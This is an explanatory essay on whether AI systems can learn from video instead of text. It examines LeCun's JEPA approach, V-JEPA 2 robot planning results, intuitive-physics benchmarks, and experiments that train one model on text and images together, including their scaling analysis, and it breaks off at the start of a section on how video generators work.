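LeCun's 2024 slides listed things that language models were not good for, including reasoning, planning, mathematics, and using tools such as search engines and calculators. The slides also had a formula for why the approach was "doomed". If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, then for an answer of n tokens:

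P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer 0.005% of the time. LeCun said this problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

These systems are now strong at mathematics and tool use. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems, where the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) measured the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, before a correction that lowered the recent values by up to 20%. Tasks that long take many thousands of tokens, so the formula can't describe how these models fail. It treats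 errors as independent, which LeCun called a very strong assumption in the interview, and that assumption fails when a model notices a mistake and goes back to fix it.

These systems are not trained on text alone, as OpenAI's summary for Astra shows. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) also discusses systems in which a language model produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. LeCun calls these "no longer pure LLMs". He has a point, since developers got much of the improvement by training models on attempts whose results a program could check. It therefore remains untested whether text prediction alone would have been enough. But the systems that made this progress still started from language, and they do much more than LeCun's 2024 list would have led a reader to expect.

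His claim about the physical world has held up better. At the RAISE Summit he pointed out that there are still no household robots or cars that drive themselves everywhere, and that no machine can do what a house cat does. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

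### How a JEPA learns

LeCun wants systems to learn from video by prediction, as language models learn from text, but without predicting pixels. Suppose that a ball in a video is equally likely to roll left or right, and that a network has to output one picture of what comes next. Take a pixel that will be white (1) if the ball goes left and black (0) if it goes right. If the network is trained to minimise squared error, its average penalty for an output p is:

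½ × (1 − p)² + ½ × p²

This is smallest at p = ½, a grey pixel. The best-scoring picture therefore shows a faint ball on each side, an outcome that never happens. LeCun gives the example of a camera panning across a room. The network can predict that there will be a wall but not the texture of the carpet, so it blurs the carpet.

A language model avoids this problem because it can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A model can't assign a probability to every possible frame in the same way, because there are 2 to the power of 1,572,864 possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels.

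LeCun's solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation of the missing or future input instead of its pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the largest published version for video at Meta, with LeCun as a co-author. Their training step works like this:

1. They cut a video clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames deep, and hide some of the blocks.
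2. A network called the encoder turns each visible block into a list of numbers, its representation.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, takes those representations and the positions of the hidden blocks, and outputs a guess at the representation of each hidden block.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, the target encoder, processes the full clip and produces the representations that the predictor should have output.
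5. The training algorithm adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the guesses closer to the targets. It then moves the target encoder's weights a small step toward the encoder's.

With E for the encoder, Ē for the target encoder, P for the predictor, x for the clip with blocks hidden, y for the full clip and m for the hidden positions, the training minimises:

loss = |P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y)|, summed over the hidden blocks

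weights of Ē ← α × weights of Ē + (1 − α) × weights of E

If α were 0.999, the target encoder would move a thousandth of the way toward the encoder at each step.

If the encoder gave the same output for every clip, prediction would be trivial and the loss would be zero. LeCun calls this collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty of the method. The slow target encoder prevents it in practice, partly because the training algorithm never adjusts that encoder directly to reduce the loss. LeCun acknowledges in his slides that nobody completely understands why methods of this kind work.

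Because the loss compares representations, the encoder can leave out whatever the predictor can't predict, such as the carpet. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

The blur argument is weaker against current video models than against earlier ones. Blur comes from training a network to produce a single best guess. Diffusion models remove noise step by step and *Emu3.5* predicts image tokens one after another, so both can produce one sharp outcome. LeCun still objects that these models learn poorer representations because they use capacity on detail. In the interview he called attempts to learn good representations by reconstructing missing parts of images "a complete failure", though the evidence described below is less one-sided.

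### V-JEPA 2 and 62 hours of robot data

Assran and colleagues trained their encoder, which has up to 1 billion parameters, on a million images and more than a million hours of internet video, over sixty times the waking hours of a four-year-old's life. Increasing the video samples from 2 million to 22 million raised the average score on six recognition tests by 1 point, while enlarging the network from 300 million to 1 billion parameters raised it by 1.5. The amount of footage wasn't what held the model back on those tests, though these small gains don't show that more video is useless.

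To see what the encoder had learned, the researchers froze it and trained a small classifier on its output. On Something-Something v2, a test of recognising hand movements such as putting one thing behind another, it reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for InternVideo2, which was trained largely by matching video to text. On a cooking dataset, the model had to predict each action one second before it began. The right action was among its five guesses 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system, which used a language model.

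Assran and colleagues then turned the video model into a world model for robots. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The predictor was trained to predict the representation of the next frame from the representation of the current frame, the gripper's position and the movement it was about to make. The video had no labels for the task or for success, and it included failed attempts.

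To control a robot, an operator supplies a photograph of the finished state. The system samples 800 possible movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and keeps the movements whose predicted representations are closest to that of the photograph. It then samples again around the best ones, for ten rounds in all, carries out the best movement and starts over. Assran and colleagues tested this on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten trials per task in each. The table compares average success rates with those of Octo, a robot controller trained on over a million recorded robot movements, which Assran and colleagues trained further on the same robot dataset.

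| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot predictor | Octo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the gripper to a place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The V-JEPA 2 team also tried the same planning method with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generation model, which had trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never managed to pick up and place an object. This is the best evidence for LeCun's design, since V-JEPA 2 did better with about a twentieth of the video.

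With only 20 attempts, though, an 80% success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 58 to 92%. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, and for picking and placing they gave the robot photographs of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal.

Video of other people's activities made up nearly all of the hours of training data, and the robot's interaction data less than a hundredth of one percent. The result therefore supports training mainly on observation, with a little interaction added at the end. Because the system lacked language, an operator could tell the robot what to do only with a picture, and Assran and colleagues leave goals stated in words to future work. To get the video encoder to answer questions, they attached it to a language model with 8 billion parameters. The combination beat others of its size on several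 video tests, but a language model with video attached is the design that LeCun's critics expect to last.

### Learning that objects persist

Psychologists test what babies know about objects by timing how long they look at possible and impossible events. Garrido and colleagues, several of whom also worked on V-JEPA 2, applied the idea to an earlier model, V-JEPA. They showed it pairs of videos that were identical except that something impossible happened in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never reappearing. They then measured the gap between V-JEPA's predicted representation of the coming frames and the one it computed when they arrived. They counted a pair as correctly classified if the gap was larger for the impossible video.

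V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, where guessing would get 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and the multimodal language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only slightly above untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues could not measure prediction error in the language models, so they gave those models a different task, asking them in words which video was impossible.

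The model did not need much data to learn intuitive physics. When Garrido and colleagues cut its training video from 15 years of tutorials to 128 hours, it still scored over 70% on every property they considered. A version with only 115 million parameters scored above 85%. Training only on short clips of hand movements left the model near chance, so the content of the video mattered more than the quantity. The researchers conclude that a system does not need built-in core knowledge to acquire an understanding of intuitive physics.

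V-JEPA did poorly on interactions between objects. A version trained only on tutorial videos learned that objects continue to exist and keep their shape, but did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such events may be too rare in the footage, or that a system may need to act on objects to learn how they interact.

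IntPhys2, a harder test that three of the people behind the V-JEPA result helped create, has since cast doubt on how far that result generalizes. It uses more realistic lighting, natural obstructions and moving cameras. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris et al., 2025) evaluated several models on it. The paper also tested LeCun's comparison fairly directly, by training a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children.

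| System | Training video | Score on IntPhys2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA, trained by Su and colleagues | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2, 654-million-parameter version | 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The same head-camera video | 53% |
| V-JEPA, trained by Garrido and colleagues | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |
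| People | | 96% |

All four models scored at or barely above chance, and neither more footage nor a child's point of view made a clear difference. The pixel predictor did as well as the JEPAs. Su and colleagues point out that 472 hours is far less than a child sees (about 3% of LeCun's 16,000 hours) and that a head camera doesn't record the child's own actions. They suspect that data on actions and movement would help. LeCun attributes the child's advantage mainly to observation, but a million hours of observation have not reproduced it on this test.

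Still, the IntPhys result shows that a network can learn to expect objects to persist, as people do, without training on text. V-JEPA's errors on that test also resembled people's, with both doing worse when the impossible event happened out of sight. This suggests that some human-like concepts come from regularities in the world and would probably appear in a system trained mainly on video. Babies have these concepts in their first year, but the experiments give no evidence about concepts such as fraud or consent.

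People also influenced what went into the training data. Assran and colleagues filtered part of their YouTube footage to resemble four datasets of human activities. A quarter of their training samples came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into named categories.

JEPA training may also make it harder to get facts out of a model. It pushes the encoder to drop details that the rest of the scene doesn't predict, and people sometimes care most about those details. For example, little else in a video of a medicine cabinet predicts the name on a particular bottle. If the encoder has dropped the name, even an honest reporter of the kind that Christiano and colleagues describe could not recover it. Training a model to predict every pixel pushes it harder to keep the name.

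### Visual learning without captions

Most image encoders in multimodal language models learn from captioned images, using a method called CLIP. Encoders trained on images alone had done worse when a language model had to answer questions about images, and many developers attributed this to the missing language. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), again including LeCun, suspected in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* that the difference came from the training data. They trained one family of encoders with captions and another without, both on the same 2 billion web images, which other researchers had collected for CLIP. The image-only family, Web-DINO, learns to give matching representations to different views of the same image. To test an encoder, they froze it, connected it to the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3, and averaged the scores on 16 sets of questions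 about images.

CLIP stopped improving at around 3 billion parameters, while the image-only Web-DINO encoders kept improving up to 7 billion, the largest size tested. From 5 billion parameters upward, Web-DINO could beat CLIP on the average score. The best Web-DINO model scored 55.2 at standard resolution, compared with 54.8 for a leading CLIP model and 56.3 for SigLIP 2, a caption-trained encoder trained on more than five times as many samples.

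Fan and colleagues also trained encoders by masking parts of an image and reconstructing the pixels, a method LeCun had called a failure. Those encoders improved with size too. They were better than Web-DINO at reading text and charts, but worse at everything else.

"Language-free" describes the training method better than the data. About half of the 2 billion images contained some writing, such as signs, labels or diagrams. When Fan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter encoder on only the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, its score on reading text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, above the 36.1 of a CLIP model trained with captions on all the images. The network could learn a good deal about written language from images alone. In the test, it also had help from Llama 3, which had already learned from text what the questions meant.

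The study shows that a network trained on images without descriptions can learn visual features that a language model can use. This supports the idea that vision and language lead to partly similar concepts. Fan and colleagues also found that the encoders' representations became more like those of language models as the encoders were trained on more images. But the study doesn't show that a system trained on images alone could reason about the content of images.

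### The size of these models

All of these models are small by the standards of frontier systems. V-JEPA 2 has a billion parameters and the largest Web-DINO has 7 billion, while LeCun's 2024 slides put typical language models at between 1 and 500 billion. The gap in compute is also large. Assran and colleagues estimated that training their largest model at full resolution throughout would take about 60 years on a single A100 chip. They raised the resolution only at the end, which cut the time by a factor of 8.4, to about seven years. At the chip's peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, that is about 7 × 10²² operations. By the rule of thumb from the Epoch forecast, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2024, or some 90 times as much.

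These experiments can't show what a JEPA would do at the scale of a frontier system, and LeCun's supporters can reasonably say that nobody has trained one that large. The IntPhys2 scores are a reason for caution, since V-JEPA 2 did no better than models trained on a few hundred hours of video. But the gains from larger encoders in both Meta studies suggest that larger models would at least improve at visual perception.

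### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta to try this at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). He told the RAISE audience that Meta's leaders had backed his research, but that in 2025 the company concentrated on catching up with its rivals on language models. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, before it had a product or a research result. The investors included Jeff Bezos's personal investment company, Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures. Alexandre Lebrun, who co-founded the medical software company Nabla, is chief executive, and LeCun is executive chairman.

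The company says it will build systems for fields where reliability, controllability and safety matter, such as industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and medical equipment. Lebrun said the money would go first to computing power. The closest thing to a published AMI model is VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter vision-language model that LeCun and several future AMI staff released in December 2025, before the company launched. According to LeMagIT, it was about as good at visual tasks as the best 2-billion-parameter models and needed almost three times fewer decoding operations. At the RAISE Summit, LeCun said AMI's video models could already spot when something impossible happens on screen. The Next Web reported this claim without a model name or score. Such an ability would be a large step forward on IntPhys2.

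Even if AMI succeeds, it may not change what the leading general-purpose systems train on. A model that predicts the behaviour of an engine or a factory could learn almost entirely from sensor data and still be a specialist tool, sold alongside assistants that learned from text. LeCun wants world models to replace language models as the route to human-level intelligence, but he doesn't expect that soon. At Brown in April 2026, he said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path.

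## Experiments that train one model on text and images together

V-JEPA 2 and Web-DINO learned from uncaptioned video and photographs. Frontier systems will almost certainly keep training on text, so what visual data adds to a model also trained on text matters more for them.

Models built on a pretrained language model can't show how much visual data teaches, because nobody can separate what they learned from it from what they already knew from text. They also can't show what the visual data could have taught if the text had not taught it first. A clean test would train two models from random parameters on the same text, and train only one of them on visual data as well.

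### How one network learns from words and frames

Tong and colleagues at Meta and New York University published tests of this kind in March 2026. The paper argues for moving beyond text, and LeCun was one of its four senior researchers, so its findings in favour of text are more credible.

Their standard model uses 1.5 billion parameters for each token. It learns from text as any language model does, by predicting the next token. From images and video frames it learns by removing noise. The caption-trained encoder SigLIP 2 first turns each frame into 256 tokens, and it stays frozen throughout. The training program then blends those tokens with random noise, and the network has to predict the direction from the noise to the clean frame. With z for the encoder's tokens, ε for the noise and t for a random number between 0 and 1:

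noisy input = (1 − t) × ε + t × z

target = z − ε

loss = |network's output − target|²

When t is close to 0, the input is almost pure noise, so to do well the network must infer the frame's content from the earlier frames and text. To generate a new frame, it starts from noise and takes 25 small steps in the direction it predicts. A separate decoder turns the result into pixels.

Predicting an encoder's representation instead of pixels fits LeCun's views. The researchers also tried giving the network raw pixels. That version generated worse pictures, but it fell behind by much less on questions about images, and it predicted text marginally better than any other version.

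Text and image tokens share the attention layers, through which tokens draw information from one another, but each kind has its own feed-forward layers, which process tokens one at a time. The separate layers raise the total to 2.3 billion parameters without adding compute, since each token uses only one set. The researchers score text prediction by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 15 is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones. In one comparison, giving images their own layers cut perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. So some of the harm that images can do to a language model comes from competition for parameters, and a developer can reduce it by adding parameters.

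### Video, captions and text prediction

The text-only baseline trained on 520 billion tokens of filtered web text. Three other models each trained on the same text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. One got plain video, one got captioned web images, and one got both, along with video with a record of the camera's movements.

On web text held out from training, the model with added video did slightly better than the baseline, the model with everything did slightly worse, and the model with captioned images did worst. Tong and colleagues also tested the models on an in-house collection of notes that differs more from the training text. All three multimodal models did slightly worse than the baseline there, though the one with video was still the best of the three. The researchers expect the gap to narrow with more training.

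The harm from captioned images seems to come from the captions. The researchers measured how much each set of captions differed from the web text, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Captions from the web scored 0.196, those from the stock-photo company Shutterstock 0.215, and captions rewritten by a model 0.286. The sets that differed more did more damage to text prediction, especially on the notes. Captions are a narrow kind of writing, and a model that reads billions of them gets worse at other kinds. But the rewritten captions gave the best results on questions about images, so a developer may accept some of that damage.

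How much images interfere with text also depends on how heavily a developer weights the image loss. By default, it counts three times as much as the text loss. When the researchers used a scheme that adjusts the weights during training, a score for how well generated images match their prompts rose from 0.570 to 0.612, but text perplexity worsened from 15.06 to 15.36.

They also trained smaller models on combinations of text and captioned Shutterstock images, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens of each, to see which kind of data helps the other. Adding text improved image generation at every amount of image data. Adding images to a fixed amount of text barely changed text prediction, with a small gain on web text and a small loss on the notes. This is the most direct evidence on whether images can replace text, because a developer who had run out of new text would also be adding images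 to a fixed amount of it.

Tong and colleagues think text helps partly because image-generation tests start from a written prompt, so a model that understands text better also produces images that match the prompt better. The benefit may therefore reflect how the tests are designed more than how well the model understands images.

In other experiments, varied training data worked better than specialised data. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of either video, captioned images or plain text answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

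### One percent of navigation data

The navigation tests used recordings from robots with cameras. Each example had four frames, a movement, and the frame that followed it. Earlier systems of this kind fed movements to the network in a special numerical form, but Tong and colleagues wrote them as ordinary text, so the model needed no new parts.

To plan a route, the system starts with a photograph of the destination. A search procedure generates 120 eight-step routes, the model predicts the last frame of each, and the procedure looks for routes whose predicted frame resembles the photograph. The researchers measured how far the planned route strayed from the true one.

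Training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of ordinary video produced better routes than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Adding captioned images or plain text also helped. In a second experiment, the researchers held the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. Results were competitive at a 1% share, and larger shares improved them little.

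One percent of 200 billion tokens is 2 billion, or about 1.5 million examples of five 256-token frames each, so the model learned to plan from far more than a handful of demonstrations. Still, the result fits Assran and colleagues' findings with V-JEPA 2, which also learned mostly by watching and needed little interaction data.

The model could also follow commands such as "get out of the shadow!", which were unlike the movements in its training data. The evidence is example sequences with no score, so it shows that such control is possible but not how reliable it is.

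### How the best mix changes with model size

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Tong and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data and found the best combination at each budget, separately for text prediction and image prediction. With C for compute, N for parameters and D for tokens, they fitted:

best N ∝ C^a and best D ∝ C^b, where a + b = 1

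Compute is proportional to model size times the amount of training data (N × D), so the exponents for model size (a) and data (b) add up to 1. For language, a was 0.47 and b was 0.53, while for vision they were 0.37 and 0.63. With ten times the compute, text prediction therefore does best with a model 3.0 times as large and 3.4 times the data, and image prediction with a model 2.3 times as large and 4.3 times the data.

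The difference looks small at a given budget, but a single network has only one size, which has to serve both kinds of data. To find how much data suits a model of size N, turn the first formula around, so that C ∝ N^(1/a), and put it into the second:

best D ∝ N^(b/a)

language: 0.53 ÷ 0.47 = 1.13

vision: 0.63 ÷ 0.37 = 1.70

visual tokens ÷ text tokens ∝ N^(1.70 − 1.13) = N^0.57

Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies the ideal ratio of visual to text tokens by 100^0.57, or about 14, and going from 1 billion to a trillion multiplies it by about 51. A developer who can't supply that much visual data has to undertrain the model on images or use far more text than text prediction calls for. At a trillion parameters, the researchers say, training on the ideal amount of visual data would take more data and compute than developers now use for language pretraining.

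A mixture-of-experts model narrows the gap. Each layer of such a model holds many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them, so the model can have many more parameters than it uses on any one token. In the scaling experiments, a sixteenth of the experts were active at a time. The exponents for data became 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision, so the same calculation gives a ratio that grows as N^0.34, where N counts only active parameters. Compared with a model with 1 billion active parameters, the ratio is about 4.8 times as large at 100 billion and 10 times as large at a trillion. A model with a trillion parameters in total but a sixteenth of them active would count as 62.5 billion, and its ratio would be only about four times as large.

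These are growth factors, so the training mix they imply depends on the ratio at 1 billion parameters. The table shows the visual share of tokens for three invented starting ratios.

| Visual tokens per text token at 1 billion parameters | Share at 1 billion | Share at 100 billion | Share at 1 trillion | Share at 1 trillion active, mixture of experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 93% | 98% | 91% |
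| 0.1 | 9% | 58% | 84% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 12% | 34% | 9% |

If the ideal training mix for a small model has even one visual token for every ten text tokens, then the ideal mix for a very large ordinary model is mostly visual. This is the best argument in these experiments for a shift to video as measured by token count, though that count depends on how many tokens each frame takes.

This mix is ideal for only one goal, though, because the researchers scored vision by how well the model removed noise from images, which mainly tests image generation. A developer who wants a model to write software or read a chart has no reason to train on that much visual data. The formula doesn't predict how much a model's reasoning, planning or knowledge would improve if it got 51 times as many frames per word.

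It is also a long extrapolation. The researchers compare models at compute budgets of up to about 10²¹ operations, roughly 6,000 times less than the usual rule of thumb gives for training the larger Llama 3 model. Small errors in the exponents therefore change the result greatly. If the vision exponent were 0.60 instead of 0.63, the growth at a trillion parameters would be 13-fold instead of 51-fold.

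### The cost of images in the Tencent runs

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, which a team at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong published in July 2026, measures how much training on images worsens a model's text prediction. The team trained models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion text tokens. Some also trained on 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of captioned images and web documents that mix text with images. A single layer turned image patches into inputs for the network, which had to learn to interpret them without a ready-made encoder. Training penalised only errors on text, so the models learned to read images but not to generate them.

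An image token takes as much compute as a text token, so the largest mixture raised total compute by 30%. The team fitted curves of loss against compute to calculate how much total compute each mixture needed to predict ordinary text as well as a text-only model. The table also shows how much of that compute went to text, and the average scores of the 3-billion-parameter models on 16 tests of language ability.

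| Multimodal tokens added to 250 billion text tokens | Extra compute if nothing else changes | Extra compute to match text-only loss | Text compute, relative to text-only training | Average score on 16 text tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 100% | 44.8 |
| 25 billion | 10% | 4.7% | 95% | 45.5 |
| 50 billion | 20% | 9.8% | 92% | 45.2 |
| 75 billion | 30% | 16.9% | 90% | 46.0 |

The fourth column may be evidence that multimodal data can replace some text. At the highest mixture, the model matched the text-only loss with 10% less text compute. It used compute equal to 27% of the text-only total on multimodal tokens, so each unit of multimodal compute replaced a little over a third of a unit of text compute. The curves compare the best models across sizes, so a developer who has already chosen a model size may not get this reduction. The multimodal tokens also include captions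 and articles, so the reduction may come from the additional text.

This study's results also conflict with the steep growth in the ideal visual share. Its data exponents were about 0.35 for ordinary text and between 0.31 and 0.38 for the multimodal examples. With an exponent of 0.38, the calculation that gave 51 for Tong and colleagues gives 1.6. With 0.31, the ratio of multimodal to text data would fall as models grew. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Tencent models had to predict only text about images, while the others also had to predict the images. If so, a developer needs a mostly visual mix to build a system that generates pictures and video, but not to build one that understands them.

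### Replacing the images with blank padding

Adding captioned images to a training set changes the text as well as the pictures. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published in October by much the same team, separates the two effects with a more careful comparison. The team trained two models at each of the six sizes, using the mixture with 75 billion multimodal tokens. One model received the images, while the other received the same captions and articles in the same order, with the same blank token in place of every image token. Both processed the same number of tokens, so any difference between them had to come from the images' content, apart from the usual chance variation between training runs.

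They measured the difference as a share of the loss:

gap = (loss with blanks − loss with images) ÷ loss with images

A positive gap means the images helped. On ordinary text, the gap ranged from −0.095% to +0.128% and averaged −0.006%. The two sets of models also had nearly the same average scores on 15 tests of general language ability. So the text saving in the July study probably came from the words around the images.

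Images helped the models predict the text that accompanied them. The improvement grew from 3.35% to 8.09% as the compute spent on multimodal data grew about 24-fold. It rose roughly as compute to the power 0.26, so ten times the compute would make it 1.8 times as large. Larger models benefited more from the images, but only when predicting text about images.

### Spatial reasoning without pictures

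Spatial tasks were the exception. Wu and colleagues gave the models 15 tests that describe a spatial problem in words, such as following directions between objects or working out where things are in a room. At the largest model size, the model trained with images scored 44.25% and the model trained with blanks scored 39.87%. Neither model received an image during the tests, so the first must have learned something from pictures that helped it solve spatial problems described in words.

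Most of the improvement came from text even here. The models trained with blanks improved from 15.10% at the smallest size to 39.87% at the largest, a gain of nearly 25 points, while images added at most 4.4 points. Images helped at five of the six sizes, but they added 3.6 points for the second-smallest model and only about 1.2 points for two larger ones. During training of the largest model, they added an average of about 3 points on locating objects and on navigation and 5 points on planning, but almost nothing on spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense.

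The planning test was Blocksworld, in which a model has to list the moves that turn a set of blocks into a given tower. Across all the problems, the scores were 27.6% for training with images and 21.0% for training with blanks. In one problem, the model had to stack ten blocks in a fixed order. The largest model trained with images succeeded on all four attempts, building the whole tower in 18 legal moves. Its counterpart trained with blanks failed all four times, and in the published example it stopped after stacking three blocks.

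The failures make it doubtful that the images taught the model how blocks behave. Out of 1,964 answers, the model trained with images broke a rule of the game in 882, compared with 427 for the model trained with blanks. Many of those errors were attempts to pick up a block that had another on top of it, a mistake that photographs of stacked objects might be expected to help prevent. The difference is partly due to the model trained with images attempting more, since a model that stops after three blocks has fewer chances to make an illegal move. Images seem to have helped the model keep track of a whole arrangement without making its individual steps more reliable.

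Correct answers can also come with faulty reasoning. The researchers read 96 answers that models of all sizes gave to eight fixed problems. Of the 27 correct answers, only 13 had a sound explanation, and nine contained a serious reasoning error.

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* had reported a similar benefit by comparing models trained with and without multimodal data. On SpatialEval, a test that includes mazes and maps described in words, the largest model scored 41.4% with the full mixture and 36.0% with text only. But the text-only model had scored 40.3% one checkpoint earlier, so the gap isn't much bigger than the normal variation between checkpoints. Each of the Tencent results comes from a single training run per setting. The October comparison is better evidence because it controls for the words, but repeating the runs with different random starting points could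 still change the size of the benefit.

### Whether visual data can replace missing text

In these tests, visual data gave models new abilities but did not make up for text they lacked. Tong and colleagues found that extra images barely helped a model trained on a fixed amount of text, and Wu and colleagues found that blank padding worked as well as real images for ordinary text prediction. Estimates of how long online video could postpone a text shortage usually count a visual token as equal to a text token, but in these experiments a visual token's value for learning language was much closer to zero.

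The forecast that text will run out is therefore a weaker argument for video than it first appears. Developers who want to improve a model's language ability with a fixed stock of text would probably do better to train on that text again or generate more. They have a reason to add visual data, whether or not text is scarce, if they want a system that can generate scenes, plan a robot's route or keep track of a layout.

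Pictures of pages may be an exception because they contain writing, as did the charts and documents in Fan and colleagues' study. A model trained on scanned books might therefore learn language from pixels, but it would still be learning from human writing.

The experiments have serious limits as a guide to frontier systems:

- The models are tiny. By the same rule of thumb as before, the trillion-token run took about 9 × 10²¹ operations, over 600 times less than the larger Llama 3, and the largest Tencent run took less still.
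- The Tencent runs used only still images, with at most 0.3 multimodal tokens for each text token. They can't show what happens when most of the mix is visual.
- The Tencent models were penalised only for errors on text, so they had less reason than a video predictor to learn how scenes change.
- The strongest evidence about video comes from one model trained on half video and half text, at one frame a second. A ball bouncing off a wall can start and finish between two frames.

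A frontier-sized model might still learn something from video that improves its language in general. In the Tencent runs, the benefit of training on images grew steadily with compute for text about images, and was largest in the largest model for spatial reasoning. *Emu3.5* trained on more than ten times as many tokens as the largest run described here, but without a matching model trained on no video, we can't tell whether video improved its language in general.

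### Why developers keep the language backbone

Training from scratch is the better experiment, but it is an expensive way to build a product. *NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a model that learned to caption web images, one starting from an existing language model and the other from random parameters. The second needed more than ten times as much data to reach a comparable loss, and it wrote worse captions even after training on much more data. The researchers attribute this to the training captions, which are poorer and less varied than the text that language models usually train on.

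The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of starting from scratch, because the second model trained only on captioned images. Tong and colleagues' models trained on ordinary text from the beginning and didn't fall behind in this way. But the comparison does reflect the choice that most developers face. A company that already has a good language model can add images to it without starting over, so native training has to produce a model that is better by enough to justify the cost of training on text again.

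Tian and colleagues also found that the language model limited performance. Enlarging it from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters kept improving the results, while enlarging the visual encoder stopped helping beyond a certain size. Larger language models could make use of larger encoders. These results are for captioning, which favours language, and might not hold for a task such as predicting the next frame of a video.

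### Concepts in a jointly trained model

The jointly trained models did about as well as the text-only models at predicting text and on language tests. So if training on text gives a model roughly human concepts, these experiments give no sign that adding images or video takes them away. This evidence is only indirect, because two models can make equally good predictions from different internal representations. None of the comparisons tested whether a person could get truthful answers more easily from one model than from the other.

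In their mixture-of-experts model, Tong and colleagues let the router decide which experts handled which tokens, then counted how many experts specialised in each kind. Most specialised in text, meaning they were at least three times as likely to process a text token as an image token. Text experts dominated the early layers, while later layers had more experts for images and more that handled both. Mostly the same experts were active when the model described images and when it generated them. The model therefore seems to process words and images separately at first and bring them together later, which would give the two some shared representations. But an expert that handles both kinds of token may still represent the word "cup" and a picture of a cup differently.

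The encoder also brought in human categories. SigLIP 2 had learned from captions which things people name, and a simple classifier could sort its output into ImageNet's named categories with 86.3% accuracy. The jointly trained network kept that information and slightly improved on it. A network trained on raw footage without such an encoder might form different categories. The Tencent models did learn from raw patches, but their only task was to predict human writing, which also pushes a network toward human categories.

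Like a JEPA's, the encoder also discards detail that cannot be recovered from the model later. From the encoder's first layer to its last, the accuracy of the ImageNet classifier rose from 12.8% to 86.3%, while the quality of images reconstructed from the layers' output fell steadily.

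## Video generators and simulated worlds

The joint-training experiments sampled video at only one frame a second. A commercial video generator has to produce about 24 frames for each second of video, each following plausibly from the last. If a network can learn how the physical world works from video, these systems should provide evidence of that.

### How a video generator learns

Most video generators work on a compressed version of the footage. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second and 1,280 by 720 pixels takes 332 million numbers to store. In a common design, a separate network shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8 and the number of frames by a factor of 4, and keeps 16 numbers for each remaining position. That leaves 6.9 million numbers, called latents, 48 times fewer than the original. Grouping the positions into two-by-two patches gives 108,000 tokens.

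The generator then learns to remove noise from the latents, much as the image models of Tong and colleagues did. The network processes all the frames of a clip together, so it can use a ball's position in one frame to work out where the ball belongs in the next.

Each clip comes with a caption, which the network receives as an extra input. The words "a dog jumps into a lake" narrow down what the noise could be hiding, so the network makes smaller errors if it learns what those words look like. Developers usually leave out some of the captions, so that the network learns to predict with and without them. To make a new video, the system starts from pure noise, makes both predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference:

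output = prediction without caption + w × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

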